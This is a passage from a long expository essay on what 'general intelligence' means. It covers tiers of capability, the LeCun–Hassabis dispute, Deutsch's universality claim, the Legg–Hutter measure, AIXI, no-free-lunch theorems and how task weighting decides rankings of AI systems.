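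The argument also assumes that the person has the right program. If an alien engineer sends her one that designs fusion reactors, she can follow it to produce the alien's designs. But then she is like Jones, who plays brilliant chess by copying two grandmasters, and the budget has to include the engineer's help. Without that program, she could try every possible program in turn, but this works only if she can recognise a good reactor design and the universe lasts long enough for her to reach one.

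Chollet gives the example of the travelling salesperson problem, in which the aim is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. People are good at this by eye, but when the aim is to find the longest route, they do worse than a rule that goes to the farthest remaining city each time. Anyone with a ruler can follow that rule, so whether humans are worse at this task than a very simple program depends on whether they may use a ruler.

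### Deutsch's argument about understanding

A clerk who calculates an alien's answers by hand doesn't need to understand them. The physicist David Deutsch makes the stronger claim that humans are "universal explainers", who can come to understand anything that can be explained. In his account, people do science by guessing at explanations and looking for mistakes in them, and this method isn't tied to any one subject. He then argues that no kind of explainer can explain more than another, just as any general-purpose computer with enough memory can run any program that another can. Beings may still differ in speed and memory, but people can make up for that with time, notebooks and machines.

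*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, an essay about the dangers of AI, bases a similar argument on how people simplify. Nobody can keep track of every trader in a city, but people can think about "the market", just as they can think of a long series of chess moves as a strategy. If mathematics can describe everything in nature, and people can work with any mathematical object once they have simplified it, then no system is beyond them in principle. The essay concedes that some systems may not fit into a human brain, but treats this as a limit of quantity that pencil and paper can reduce.

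LeCun objects that people feel general only because they can't imagine the tasks they have no grasp of. If he is right, nobody being able to name something incomprehensible is weak evidence that no such thing exists. Yampolskiy quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming, who said "Perhaps there are thoughts we cannot think," just as there are things that dogs can smell and we can't.

But Hamming's comparison may support Deutsch. Chemists have built instruments that detect and measure substances no human can smell. Notation may extend thought as instruments extend the senses. Mathematicians routinely prove theorems about 16-dimensional spaces, though nobody can picture four or more dimensions and Chollet says that people are effectively unable to handle them. Anyone who doesn't count such proofs as understanding needs to say what a being that did understand these spaces could do that the mathematicians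 can't.

The length of an explanation is a harder limit to overcome. A person who read 250 words a minute for 16 hours a day over 80 years would get through about seven billion words. If the shortest explanation of something is longer than that, nobody can read it in a lifetime. A group could divide it up, but no member would have read all of it. Deutsch could reply that people might one day extend their lives or their memories. His claim would then be about what humans could become, so the earlier distinction between having an ability and being able to acquire it applies.

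A commenter on *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* objected that universality is a low bar. A memory and a simple set of rules are enough to run any program, and people built computers that could do this decades ago. Many animals' brains may be general in the same sense. On this view, humans outperform other animals because language and culture let them accumulate useful ideas over generations.

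The essay's author replied that general intelligence requires both the ability to run any program and a way of planning with newly formed ideas. For example, someone who had forgotten noughts and crosses could read the rules, think for an hour and then reliably beat an opponent who moves at random, without playing a practice game. The reader answered that some programs already plan with new abstractions, and that this has not made them generally capable.

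The objection is a serious problem for using universality to rank systems. If being able to run any program were enough, a home computer from 1985 with an endless supply of disks would reach the third tier. Deutsch can reply that the computer doesn't create explanations until someone installs a program that does. But then his conclusion depends on the claim that humans have such a program and that it has no blind spots, which LeCun and Yampolskiy deny.

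### LeCun against Hassabis

Two prominent AI researchers argued publicly about this in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist, because people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence and human intelligence is highly specialised. He gave the example of chess, at which he said "we suck". Good play requires searching through many possible continuations, and human brains lack the speed and memory to do that.

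Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent. He argued that a system is general if its architecture can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described human brains and today's large AI models as approximate Turing machines. Elon Musk sided with Hassabis.

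The Decoder reports Hassabis as saying that it is amazing humans invented chess at all. Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human player, may not play perfectly, but he has a finite memory and limited time to choose a move. LeCun would agree, but he regards these limits as proof that people are specialised, whereas Hassabis thinks a definition of generality should set them aside.

LeCun returned to the subject in February 2026 with three co-authors, in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They deny that they confused the two terms, and say that humans have neither kind of intelligence. They doubt that the brain is approximately a Turing machine. Even if it is, they argue, people's finite memory, time and attention let them handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems". They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess for a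 human but not objectively good, and say that a program that beats him easily isn't hard to write.

But humans wrote that program. If people may use the tools they have built, as the collective reading of "all living humans" allows, then people can produce every strong move a chess computer has played. Carlsen's weakness at chess compared with a computer is good evidence about what one person can do unaided, but much weaker evidence about what humanity can do.

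People also disagree about what "general" means. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports the view that humans are "paradigm examples of general intelligence", while a pocket calculator lacks it despite its superhuman arithmetic. On that view, saying that humans are not general is like saying that no one is tall because giraffes exist. A person can accept this and still think that humans are nowhere near the third tier, because a standard example of general intelligence need not be its upper limit.

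### Counting functions

The "tiny sliver" comes from arithmetic. Suppose a letting agent asks each applicant five yes-or-no questions. There are 2⁵, or 32, possible sets of answers. A policy specifies whether to accept or reject an applicant for each of the 32 sets, so there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible policies. In general, n binary inputs have 2ⁿ combinations, which allow 2^(2ⁿ) functions from inputs to a yes-or-no output.

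| Inputs | Combinations of inputs | Possible functions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 32 | 4,294,967,296 |
| 9 | 512 | About 10¹⁵⁴ |

With nine inputs, the number of possible functions already exceeds Lloyd's limit on operations. LeCun has made this argument about sight. If each of the roughly one million nerve fibres from an eye is on or off, there are 2 to the power of 2^1,000,000 possible functions, and the brain can compute almost none of them.

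The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't distinguish between being able to learn any one policy and having learned them all. No letting agent could learn all 4.3 billion policies, since just counting them at one per second would take 136 years. But she could learn whichever one her employer chose, because she would only have to memorise 32 rows, which might take an afternoon. Each of the 4.3 billion policies is therefore within her range, given an afternoon to learn it. Hassabis claims that a general system can learn anything, given the resources, which doesn't require it to have learned everything in advance.

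This defence fails for humans when there are more inputs. Most functions follow no pattern, so a person can learn one only by memorising every row. At one row per second for 80 years, a person could learn any function of 31 inputs, but not every function of 32. Memory sets a higher limit. If a brain can hold 10¹⁵ bits, which is a generous guess, it could store any function of 49 inputs, but not every function of 50.

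But the same reasoning applies to every other intelligence in this universe. A computer made from all the matter Lloyd counts, with 10⁹⁰ bits of memory, could store any function of 298 inputs but not most functions of 300, let alone a million. The most powerful mind that physics allows could therefore handle only a tiny share of possible visual functions too. Humans fall far short of "anything at all", but so does the whole third tier, so the count doesn't measure how far humans are from the top of that tier.

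To find that out, we would need to look at tasks that some physically possible system can do and humans can't. Chess supports LeCun's case better than the number of functions does, because chess programs exist.

### Learning or doing, and at what?

Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AGI by whether the system must already be able to do the tasks or only be able to learn them, and by which tasks count. They give four answers to the second question. The table adds an example of each and its approximate place on the ladder.

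| Which tasks count | Example | Place on the ladder |
|---|---|---|
| Anything | Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence | Any intelligence in any possible universe |
| Anything important | Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence | Above all living humans, but short of the whole third tier |
| Anything humans can do | Hassabis's definition of AGI | All living humans |
| Anything important that humans can do | OpenAI's charter | Part of the tier of all living humans |

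Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence is a proposed goal for AI in which a system can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and also adapt to useful tasks outside the human range. Its proponents would measure it by how quickly it learns. They reject the goal of doing every possible task as impossible, because a system that spreads a finite amount of energy over an infinite number of tasks has almost none left for each. They also reject definitions of general intelligence limited to human tasks, because these aren't really general and because people are bad at many useful things.

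The proposal doesn't fully define what would be the third tier. Which non-human tasks count depends on what "useful" means, and Goldfeder and colleagues leave that definition to others. They are also inconsistent about the human tasks, since their abstract says the system must exceed humans only at the important ones. Two people could therefore agree on what a system can do but disagree about whether it qualifies.

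The objection about energy is strongest against a system that prepares for every task in advance. A system that learns each task as it comes up can devote all its energy to that task. Goldfeder and colleagues argue for adaptability on similar grounds, and accept that a general system could match a specialist if it built specialised internal parts. Yampolskiy also notes that a program can contain many algorithms and choose between them. A single system might therefore come close to the third tier at most tasks, behind the specialists only by the time it takes to learn.

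In these tiers, time spent learning a task counts toward the budget for doing it, as it did for the paralegal with three years to learn Portuguese. People who ask whether a system can "do" a task and people who ask whether it can "learn" it may only have different deadlines in mind.

### The same budget for everyone

The answer to whether a human already matches every possible intelligence in this universe changes with what she may use:

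| What one person gets | Does she reach the third tier? |
|---|---|
| A lifetime and no tools | No, since ordinary chess programs beat her |
| A lifetime and today's computers | No, since physics seems to allow perfect chess and she can't work it out |
| Unlimited time and paper, and a program for each task | Yes, if a computer can simulate all of physics, but so does an old laptop with unlimited storage |
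| Unlimited time and paper, and no help | Yes, if Deutsch is right |

LeCun and his co-authors are describing the first row, while Hassabis and Deutsch are describing something close to the last. Most of their disagreement would disappear if they specified a resource limit. They would still disagree about Deutsch's claim that human thought has no blind spots, which no resource limit, however large, can settle.

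This universe also can't supply unlimited paper, because every sheet uses some of Lloyd's 10⁹⁰ bits. Comparing a person who has endless time and memory with an alien who has to obey physics would be unfair. If the alien gets endless time and memory too, it belongs to the fourth tier.

A fair comparison between two intelligences would give them the same mass and the same time. A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and, by one estimate, does the equivalent of roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. The Margolus–Levitin theorem limits the same mass to nearly 10⁵¹ operations a second. Today's AI systems are also far below that limit. The extra speed would not help at noughts and crosses, but it would help a great deal with breaking ciphers. Nobody knows how much better than people it is possible to be at designing a vaccine or running a law firm.

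## Matching any intelligence in any possible universe

The fourth tier removes the limits that this universe puts on matter, energy and time. How much that adds depends on which universes count as possible.

### Other laws, computable universes and consistent universes

Some people have in mind universes with different physical laws, such as a higher speed of light or far more matter. These differences mainly add resources, so someone there could write down a text of 10²⁰⁰ random bits, or try every 512-bit key to a cipher one at a time. Stranger laws might add more. If a computer's first step took one second and each later step took half as long as the one before, it would finish infinitely many steps in two seconds. It is unclear whether "other physical laws" covers such a universe, so this version of the tier has no definite top.

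Computer scientists usually count a universe as possible if it is *computable*, meaning that some program could simulate it. Such a universe can be as large and last as long as you like. It can include chance events, because the program only has to calculate their odds. Any intelligence in the universe is part of the simulation, so a program given the same chance outcomes could produce whatever that intelligence produces. This version of the tier contains everything that some program can work out, however long it takes.

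The widest version includes every universe that someone could describe without contradicting themselves. One of these *consistent* universes might contain a device that correctly determines whether any given program will ever stop. Even there, nobody could name the largest prime number, because there isn't one.

### The halting problem

The box would solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program eventually stops. No program can do this. Suppose a program H always gave the right answer. We could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code, then runs forever if H outputs "it stops" and stops at once if H outputs "it never stops". H would be wrong about D in both cases, so H cannot exist.

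Legg points out in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that every finite text is computable, because a program can contain it. That includes the correct "yes" or "no" about whether any one program halts, so some program can still give each individual answer. But no program can correctly answer every halting question a tester might choose when the tester's program can be any length.

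By the same argument, nobody can use the box to tell which programs stop when those programs may consult the box themselves. That would take a stronger box, which would have the same limit for programs that consult it, and so on at every level. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, use a standard series of such levels to measure how far from computable a problem is. So if all consistent universes count, there is always a more capable intelligence, and none could match all the others.

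Our universe may well be computable, as the argument from pencil and paper assumed. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) says that no law of standard physics is known to be uncomputable, but *Solomonoff induction* (2026) notes that this assumption is hard to check. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) mentions the physicist Roger Penrose's proposal that explaining consciousness may require new, possibly uncomputable, physics. If he is right, an intelligence in this universe might do things that no intelligence in a computable universe can. The third tier would then no longer fit inside the computable version of the fourth.

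### The Legg–Hutter measure

Legg and Hutter based their measure of intelligence on computable environments. An *environment* is anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards. In one of their examples, someone tosses two coins each round, and the agent guesses how many will land heads and keeps the coins if it is right. The guesses are actions, the fallen coins are observations and the money is the reward. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. If they are biased, a good agent will notice and change its guess.

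The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- The sum Σ runs over every computable environment μ that pays out no more than 1 in total.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in μ.
- K(μ) is the complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of μ, which halves with every extra bit.

K is easiest to understand for texts. A trillion zeros have a very low K, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A trillion random bits almost always have a K of about a trillion, because there are far fewer short programs than texts of that length. Fewer than one text in a thousand can be printed by a program more than ten bits shorter than the text.

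The weights can't all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same first four numbers and then 58, but 58 would be marked wrong on an intelligence test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) agrees with judging agents across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

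### A sum over three environments

Suppose there are only three environments, and an agent in each has two buttons, left and right. The available reward is 1/2 on the first press and halves with each press after that.

- Steady pays the reward for pressing right.
- Switch pays it whenever the agent presses a different button from last time, so it pays nothing on the first press.
- Slide is adapted from Legg and Hutter's example of a playground slide. At the bottom, pressing left means resting, which earns a sixteenth of the reward. Pressing right means climbing, which earns nothing, but the next press pays in full whichever button it is, and the agent is back at the bottom.

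The complexities in this table are invented, and real ones would be much larger. The learner presses right first. If that earns a reward, it keeps pressing right, and otherwise it alternates.

| Environment | K | Weight | Always right | Alternates, right first | Random | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 2 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Switch | 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Slide | 4 | 1/16 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
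| Score | | | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.33 |

For the agent that always presses right, the sum is 1/4 × 1 + 1/8 × 0 + 1/16 × 1/3, or about 0.27. This is higher than the alternating agent's sum, even though the alternating agent earns some reward in all three environments and the agent that always presses right earns none in Switch. Swapping the weights of Steady and Switch would reverse the two agents' ranking. The real weights depend partly on which universal Turing machine (in effect, which programming language) runs the programs.

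The learner does best because its first press tells it something. No agent could beat it in any of the three environments.

A specialist scores badly in the full sum. Legg and Hutter expect IBM's chess computer Deep Blue to score lower than a simple program that only keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation. They don't know how well a person would do. People should easily master very simple environments, but much of the human brain is specialised for human senses.

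### AIXI

Hutter had already described the agent with the highest possible score in 2000, and named it AIXI. It works like this:

1. Treat every computable environment as a hypothesis, with 2^(−K) as its starting weight.
2. After each observation, raise the weights of the hypotheses that made it likely and lower the rest.
3. Consider every possible course of future actions and observations, and take the action with the highest expected reward, averaged over the weighted hypotheses.

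If the three environments above were the only ones, AIXI would behave exactly like the learner.

The first two steps are close to a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. It is very efficient with data. If a program generates a sequence of ones and zeros without any randomness, the number of wrong predictions the method makes is at most a fixed multiple of the program's length, even if the sequence never ends.

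No computer can run AIXI, because it would have to weigh infinitely many hypotheses and calculate K, which isn't computable either. Calculating K means confirming that a program is the shortest one that prints a text. That requires knowing which shorter programs will run forever without printing it, which again means solving the halting problem.

### No program succeeds everywhere

AIXI has the best average performance, but the fourth tier seems to require success in every universe. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) give a short proof that no program can achieve this.

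For any deterministic agent that a computer can run, there is an environment in which it never gets a reward. The environment has two buttons and contains a copy of the agent's program. Before each press, it runs the copy on everything that has happened so far to predict which button the agent will press, and rewards only the other one. A different agent that always pressed the other button would get the maximum reward. The environment is computable because the original agent is, so Legg and Hutter's sum includes it.

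For the learner in the table, this environment rewards left, then right, then left, and so on. The learner presses right, gets nothing, then alternates and is wrong every time. A much simpler agent that alternates, starting with left, would collect every reward.

Random choices don't solve the problem. Legg considers random guessing in prediction, where an opponent can estimate the odds of each guess and make the less likely one correct. The predictor then does no better than a coin toss.

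Legg also shows that the sequence that defeats a predictor can be generated by a program barely longer than the predictor's own, so every simple predictor fails on some simple sequence. To learn every sequence with a complexity of up to a million bits, a predictor must itself be roughly a million bits long or more, so no short program can predict nearly everything.

For a large system, the punishing environment may hardly affect the score. Llama-3-8B, the small language model from earlier, has eight billion adjustable numbers. At 16 bits each, a copy takes up 128 billion bits, so an environment containing a copy could have a weight as small as 2 to the power of minus 128 billion.

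AIXI avoids this trap only because it isn't computable. An environment containing a copy of AIXI wouldn't be computable either, so it isn't among the hypotheses AIXI sums over. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter use this to prove that no computer can run AIXI. If one could, the punishing environment would be among AIXI's hypotheses. After enough unrewarded presses, AIXI would expect almost no reward from its usual button. The punishing environment would fit everything AIXI had seen, and in that environment the other button would give full reward, so AIXI would press it. But the environment is defined to predict AIXI's choice correctly, so this is a contradiction.

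Even an uncomputable agent isn't guaranteed to succeed. Lattimore and Hutter describe an environment where "up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives nothing. To do well there, an agent must eventually stop trying long runs of "down". A second environment is the same except that a long enough run of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 on every later press. The agent never discovers this because it has stopped trying runs that long, and if it kept trying them, it would do worse in the first environment. Lattimore and Hutter prove that, for all ordinary ways of valuing future rewards, no agent, computable or not, eventually plays perfectly in every computable environment.

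Legg and Hutter give a grimmer example. A man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" The player gets the note only by saying yes. By the thirteenth note, a sensible player says yes every time. But the player doesn't know that the man will shoot anyone who says yes to the thirteenth. Someone not smart enough to notice the pattern might say no and live, but we wouldn't call that the more intelligent choice.

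So the fourth tier can require a high average over possible universes, but not success in all of them. This is weaker than the requirement for the lower tiers, where a system must cover everything the reference class can do. Technically, the lower tiers have the same problem, because anyone with a copy of a deterministic program can set it a task that it will always fail. Testers can exclude tasks built from the system's own code from the lower tiers, but not from the fourth, which by definition includes every computable environment.

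### AIXI as the end of a scale

Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, use AIXI to define "universal AI", the upper limit of a continuous scale of machine intelligence. AGI, which they take to be roughly the level of a median human, is lower on the scale than ASI, which outperforms large groups of experts. Because the Legg–Hutter score is continuous, they see no need to fix the exact scores at which AGI and ASI begin.

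The scale offers two ways to study superintelligence, from below and from above. Forecasters can extrapolate from today's systems, but superintelligence may be very different from what they predict. The theory of AIXI instead gives upper bounds, such as a limit on how quickly any system can learn from data.

Genewein and colleagues also connect the theory to current AI. A model that predicts text well can also compress it, because predictable text needs fewer bits. Training a large language model on the internet may therefore approximate Solomonoff's method with limited resources. Adding explicit planning would bring the system closer to AIXI. They think this gives some reason to expect that current methods could lead to superintelligence, but say the argument is neither complete nor conclusive. Even if it is right, it leaves open how much computing power would be needed.

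They add that AIXI should be compared with a training method rather than a finished language model, because the finished model has already learned from a great deal of data and AIXI starts with none. A specialised method may beat AIXI on a narrow set of tests even when both have the same data, but AIXI eventually wins as the set of tests grows.

Their scale differs from the ladder of tiers because the Legg–Hutter score is an average. As with the AGI test's score out of 100, a system could beat a paralegal's score and still fail at something she can do. Genewein and colleagues accept that real systems may be uneven in this way.

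### What the fourth tier adds to the third

Any machine that people build is an intelligence in this universe, so it can't produce anything beyond the third tier. If Lloyd's physical limits are right, no such machine can reach the fourth tier, because some intelligence in a larger universe could write down 10²⁰⁰ random bits, which no machine here could do. A forecast that AI will one day match any intelligence in any possible universe is therefore wrong unless physicists are badly mistaken about those limits, in which case the third tier is higher than they think.

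The fourth tier is usually defended as an ideal for researchers to approximate. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) seems to support this by proving that computable agents can get arbitrarily close to AIXI's score. They only need a table of what AIXI would do in the first k rounds, since later rewards count for less and less.

The size of this table depends on how quickly rewards lose value. Suppose there are four things an agent might observe in each round, counting the reward as part of the observation, and it has to come within 0.01 of AIXI's score:

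| Value of a reward one round later | Rounds the table must cover | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 | 5,461 |
| 95% | 90 | About 5 × 10⁵³ |
| 99% | 459 | About 7 × 10²⁷⁵ |

An ordinary laptop could hold the first table. At one bit per silicon atom, the second would weigh about twelve times as much as Jupiter. The third needs far more than the 10⁹⁰ bits in Lloyd's estimate for the whole observable universe. A clever program might do as well in much less space, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that one exists. So a machine can come as close to AIXI as anyone likes if the universe is large enough, but our universe may be too small.

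Somebody would also have to fill in the table. In their paper on computability, Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal can guide research only if some program can approach it through a series of provisional answers that eventually stop changing. The halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops, meets this condition. A second program can answer "it never stops" and change its answer if the first one stops. Its final answer is always right, but there is no general way to tell when an answer is final. AIXI doesn't meet the condition, partly because it may have to decide whether two actions are exactly equally good. They show that a version that accepts a nearly best action does meet it. Its provisional answers improve in the long run, but its users wouldn't know how good they were at any given time.

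Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, point out that building a test from the measure isn't straightforward. Genewein and colleagues write that programs approximating AIXI do exist and improve with more computing, but that the brute-force ones need very rapidly growing amounts of it for steady gains. They compare the theory to thermodynamics, which doesn't immediately show how to build a modern engine.

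Getting closer to AIXI is also a doubtful engineering goal, for much the same reason that Goldfeder and colleagues reject the goal of doing every possible task. On fixed hardware, improving a program's average performance across all computable environments could take resources away from useful work. The theory is more useful as a description of what a general learner has to do, such as comparing explanations and planning ahead. That description still has gaps. AIXI can stop exploring too early, although *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reports that adding deliberate exploration reduces the problem.

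If the possible universes are the computable ones, every intelligence in them is computable. AIXI isn't, so it can't exist in any of the universes it models, and it lies beyond the tier it is supposed to represent. That tier has no best member, because for every computable agent there is another with a slightly higher score. AIXI also can't model an environment that contains itself or another AIXI. Genewein and colleagues cite *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* as a recent extension of the theory that handles both cases.

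The fourth tier is more useful for distinguishing limits that more hardware could overcome from limits that it could not. Suppose a company promises that its future AI will play perfect chess and find every program that could run forever. Perfect chess may need an enormous computer, but it seems physically possible. No amount of hardware would be enough to find every such program, in our universe or any other computable one. The AI could still check most of the programs that people actually write, so customers should ask how it will handle the rest.

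## Why the choice of tasks decides the ranking

The Legg–Hutter score can rank any two agents, but only because it gives every environment a weight. Other overall scores also need a *task weighting*, a rule for how much each task counts. People can compare systems without one, but they can't rank most pairs.

### Two systems and four tasks

Suppose a law office tests two AI systems, C and D, on four tasks. The success rates are invented.

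| Task | System C | System D |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise a lease | 98% | 90% |
| Find where two contracts conflict | 95% | 80% |
| Arrange a hearing by phone | 50% | 85% |
| Calm an angry client | 60% | 80% |

If all four tasks count equally, D beats C by 83.8% to 75.8%. If the office gives the two document tasks 40% of the weight each and the other two 10% each, C beats D by 88.2% to 84.5%. The systems tie when the document tasks together get about 71% of the weight.

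The office could refuse to choose weights and call one system better only if it *dominates* the other, which means doing at least as well on every task and better on at least one. A system that dominates another scores higher under any weights, as long as every task counts for something. If each system does better on some task, either can come out ahead, because the office can put nearly all the weight on a task that favours it. So dominance settles exactly those comparisons that don't depend on the weights. Neither C nor D dominates the other, so their order depends on the weights.

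Dominance also becomes rarer as the list of tasks grows. If a coin toss decided which of two systems was better at each task, the chance that one dominated the other would be one in eight with four tasks and about one in 524,000 with 20. Real dominance is more common than this because a system that is better at one task tends to be better at others, but it is still rare between a person and an AI system with very uneven abilities.

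The ladder of tiers avoids weights in much the same way. To reach a tier, a system must be able to do every task in the reference class's range, regardless of how much anyone cares about a particular task, such as making phone calls. The drawback is that a system missing one task fails just as a system missing thousands does. If a definition requires only "most" tasks, as the one in OpenAI's charter does, somebody has to decide how much each task counts.

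### Counting tasks

Counting every task equally doesn't make a ranking neutral, because the result still depends on what counts as one task, just as the jobs test for AGI depends on whether we count workers or job titles. Suppose 60 of an island's 100 workers are cashiers and the other 40 each have a different job. A machine that can only work a till can do the jobs of 60% of the workers but only one of the 41 kinds of job, or about 2%. If the other workers each earn four times as much as a cashier, the machine can do jobs that account for 27% of the island's wages.

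Splitting a task changes the result too. Suppose the law office replaces "summarise a lease" with ten tasks, one for each kind of property, and each system does equally well on all ten. With 13 tasks of equal weight, C now beats D by 91.2% to 88.1%, although neither system has changed.

The tiers are less sensitive to how tasks are split, because a system that can summarise all ten kinds of lease covers them whether they count as one task or ten. But splitting can reveal a failure that the reliability threshold hid. If 2% of leases are for farms and C fails only on those, it still succeeds on 98% of leases overall. If "summarise a farm lease" is a separate task, C can't do it and falls short of any paralegal who can. So although the tiers need no weights, they still depend on how someone divides the work into tasks.

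### Equal weights for every possible problem

Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that all search methods are equally good when averaged over every possible problem with equal weight. We therefore can't rank search methods by including every problem to avoid choosing tasks.

In their setting, a method looks for a good option among a finite number of options. It checks one at a time, learns that option's value, and never checks the same one twice. A problem f assigns a value to every option. Let d be a possible sequence of values from the first m checks. For any two methods a₁ and a₂,

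Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂)

where the sum covers every possible problem f. The two methods therefore have the same average performance, however someone scores the values they find.

The smallest interesting case has three boxes, A, B and C, each of which holds a prize or is empty, so there are eight possible problems. One method opens the boxes in the order A, B, C, and the other in the order C, B, A. The table shows how many boxes each method opens to find its first prize.

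| Boxes with a prize | Starting from A | Starting from C |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never | Never |
| C | 3 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| B and C | 2 | 1 |
| A | 1 | 3 |
| A and C | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 2 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |

Both methods find a prize with their first box in four of the problems, with their second in two and with their third in one. A method that chooses each box based on what was in the previous ones does no better, because every box it opens before the first prize is empty.

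Learning from experience doesn't help either. If A and B turn out to hold prizes, two of the eight problems remain, one with a prize in C and one without, so any guess about C is right half the time.

The general result goes against common sense. For example, a method that always moves uphill is no better at finding the highest point than one that always moves downhill, averaged over all possible landscapes. Any method that beats random search on some problems must do worse than random search on the rest.

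An AI agent cannot escape the theorem by containing many algorithms and choosing between them, as Yampolskiy claims, because a rule for choosing between algorithms is itself an algorithm. The same point undermines his claim that one agent with every existing AI ability would beat any person on average. If all tasks count equally, the agent could win only by making more checks. That is possible in practice, because the theorem compares methods after the same number of checks and ignores how long those checks take.

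### Our world is not a uniform sample

The usual reply is that real problems are not a random sample of all possible ones. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, point out that giving every possible problem equal weight makes evidence worthless. Even after a thousand years of blue skies, a green sky tomorrow would be just as likely as a blue one. Chollet argues that the laws of physics make our universe a specialised environment. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) adds that real learning problems share a lot of structure, and that neural networks are well suited to it.

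Igel and Toussaint (2004), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions*, show that methods tie on a set of equally likely problems exactly when rearranging the values in any problem in the set always gives a problem in the set. Of the 255 possible sets of problems in the box game, only 15 meet this condition. One is the set of three problems with exactly one prize. If the single prize is never in C, the condition fails, and finding the prize takes an average of 1.5 boxes starting from A but 2.5 starting from C.

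The share of sets that meet the condition shrinks extremely fast as problems get larger. Realistic restrictions, such as a rule that the highest point in a landscape is never next to the lowest, also break the condition. Methods then no longer tie, but the better ones may have only a small advantage.

Because the world has structure, some methods do work better than others in practice, but this doesn't determine how to weight the tasks. Wolpert and Macready show that a method's performance depends on how well it matches the probabilities of the problems it faces. People who agree that the world has structure may still disagree about those probabilities, and therefore about which system is better.

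### Weights based on simplicity

Legg and Hutter addressed this in *Universal Intelligence* by giving simpler environments more weight. Lattimore and Hutter apply the same idea to learning from labelled examples. They prove that some method does better than guessing with these weights, but they call the result "unfortunately extremely weak" because the advantage may be tiny.

A method that always picks the simplest rule that fits its examples still needs suitable examples. For example, suppose 16 items are numbered in binary from 0000 to 1111, and the correct label for each is its first digit. If the method is given only the first eight items, all labelled 0, the simplest rule is probably "always 0", which is wrong for the other eight. If it is given a random selection, it will very likely find the right rule.

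A bigger difficulty is the choice of *reference machine*, the programming language used to describe the environments. For a method that only makes predictions, the choice hardly matters in the long run. Changing the language changes the complexity K of any text by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two languages. The limit on the total number of wrong predictions also changes by at most a fixed amount.

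Leike and Hutter proved that agents have no such protection. For example, suppose an environment has two buttons, and pressing left first brings full reward forever while pressing right first brings none. Some reference machine gives this environment 99% of the total weight and divides the other 1% among all other environments. An agent that can only press left then scores at least 0.99, while an agent that presses right first scores at most 0.01, however capable it is elsewhere.

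They use this construction to show that AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score on its own machine, can score almost zero on another. They also prove that any computable agent, including one that does nothing, can score as close to the maximum as anyone likes on a suitably chosen machine.

AIXI can also perform badly if its builder chooses a bad machine. Leike and Hutter describe a *dogmatic* machine, which gives about half the weight to an environment that behaves normally as long as AIXI follows a certain fixed policy. If AIXI departs from the policy even once, the environment never gives it another reward.

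AIXI can't discover that the threat is false without departing from the policy, so it follows the policy unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. If its task is to predict ones and zeros, and the policy gets only every third digit right, AIXI will do worse than random guessing.

Leike and Hutter agree that such machines are unnatural, but nobody has managed to define a natural one, so it is hard to rule these machines out on the grounds that nobody would choose them. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to find a definition by imagining repeated jumps from one machine to another, with a jump more likely when the translator between the two was shorter. He looked for long-run probabilities that would favour the natural machines, but no such probabilities exist.

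Another proposal is to accept only machines with short translators to and from an ordinary language. Someone still has to choose the ordinary language, and the rule may not exclude the bad machines. To make AIXI follow the dogmatic policy whenever it expects more than 1% of the maximum reward, the translator from the ordinary machine to the dogmatic one needs only about seven bits. The translator in the other direction has to describe the policy, but a policy like "do nothing" has a very short description.

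AIXI would depend less on its universal Turing machine if it explored more. Leike and Hutter cite a version that eventually does well on average in every computable environment, but it has to try actions it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. More exploration also wouldn't fix the score, which would still depend on the weights given to the environments.

### No weights at all

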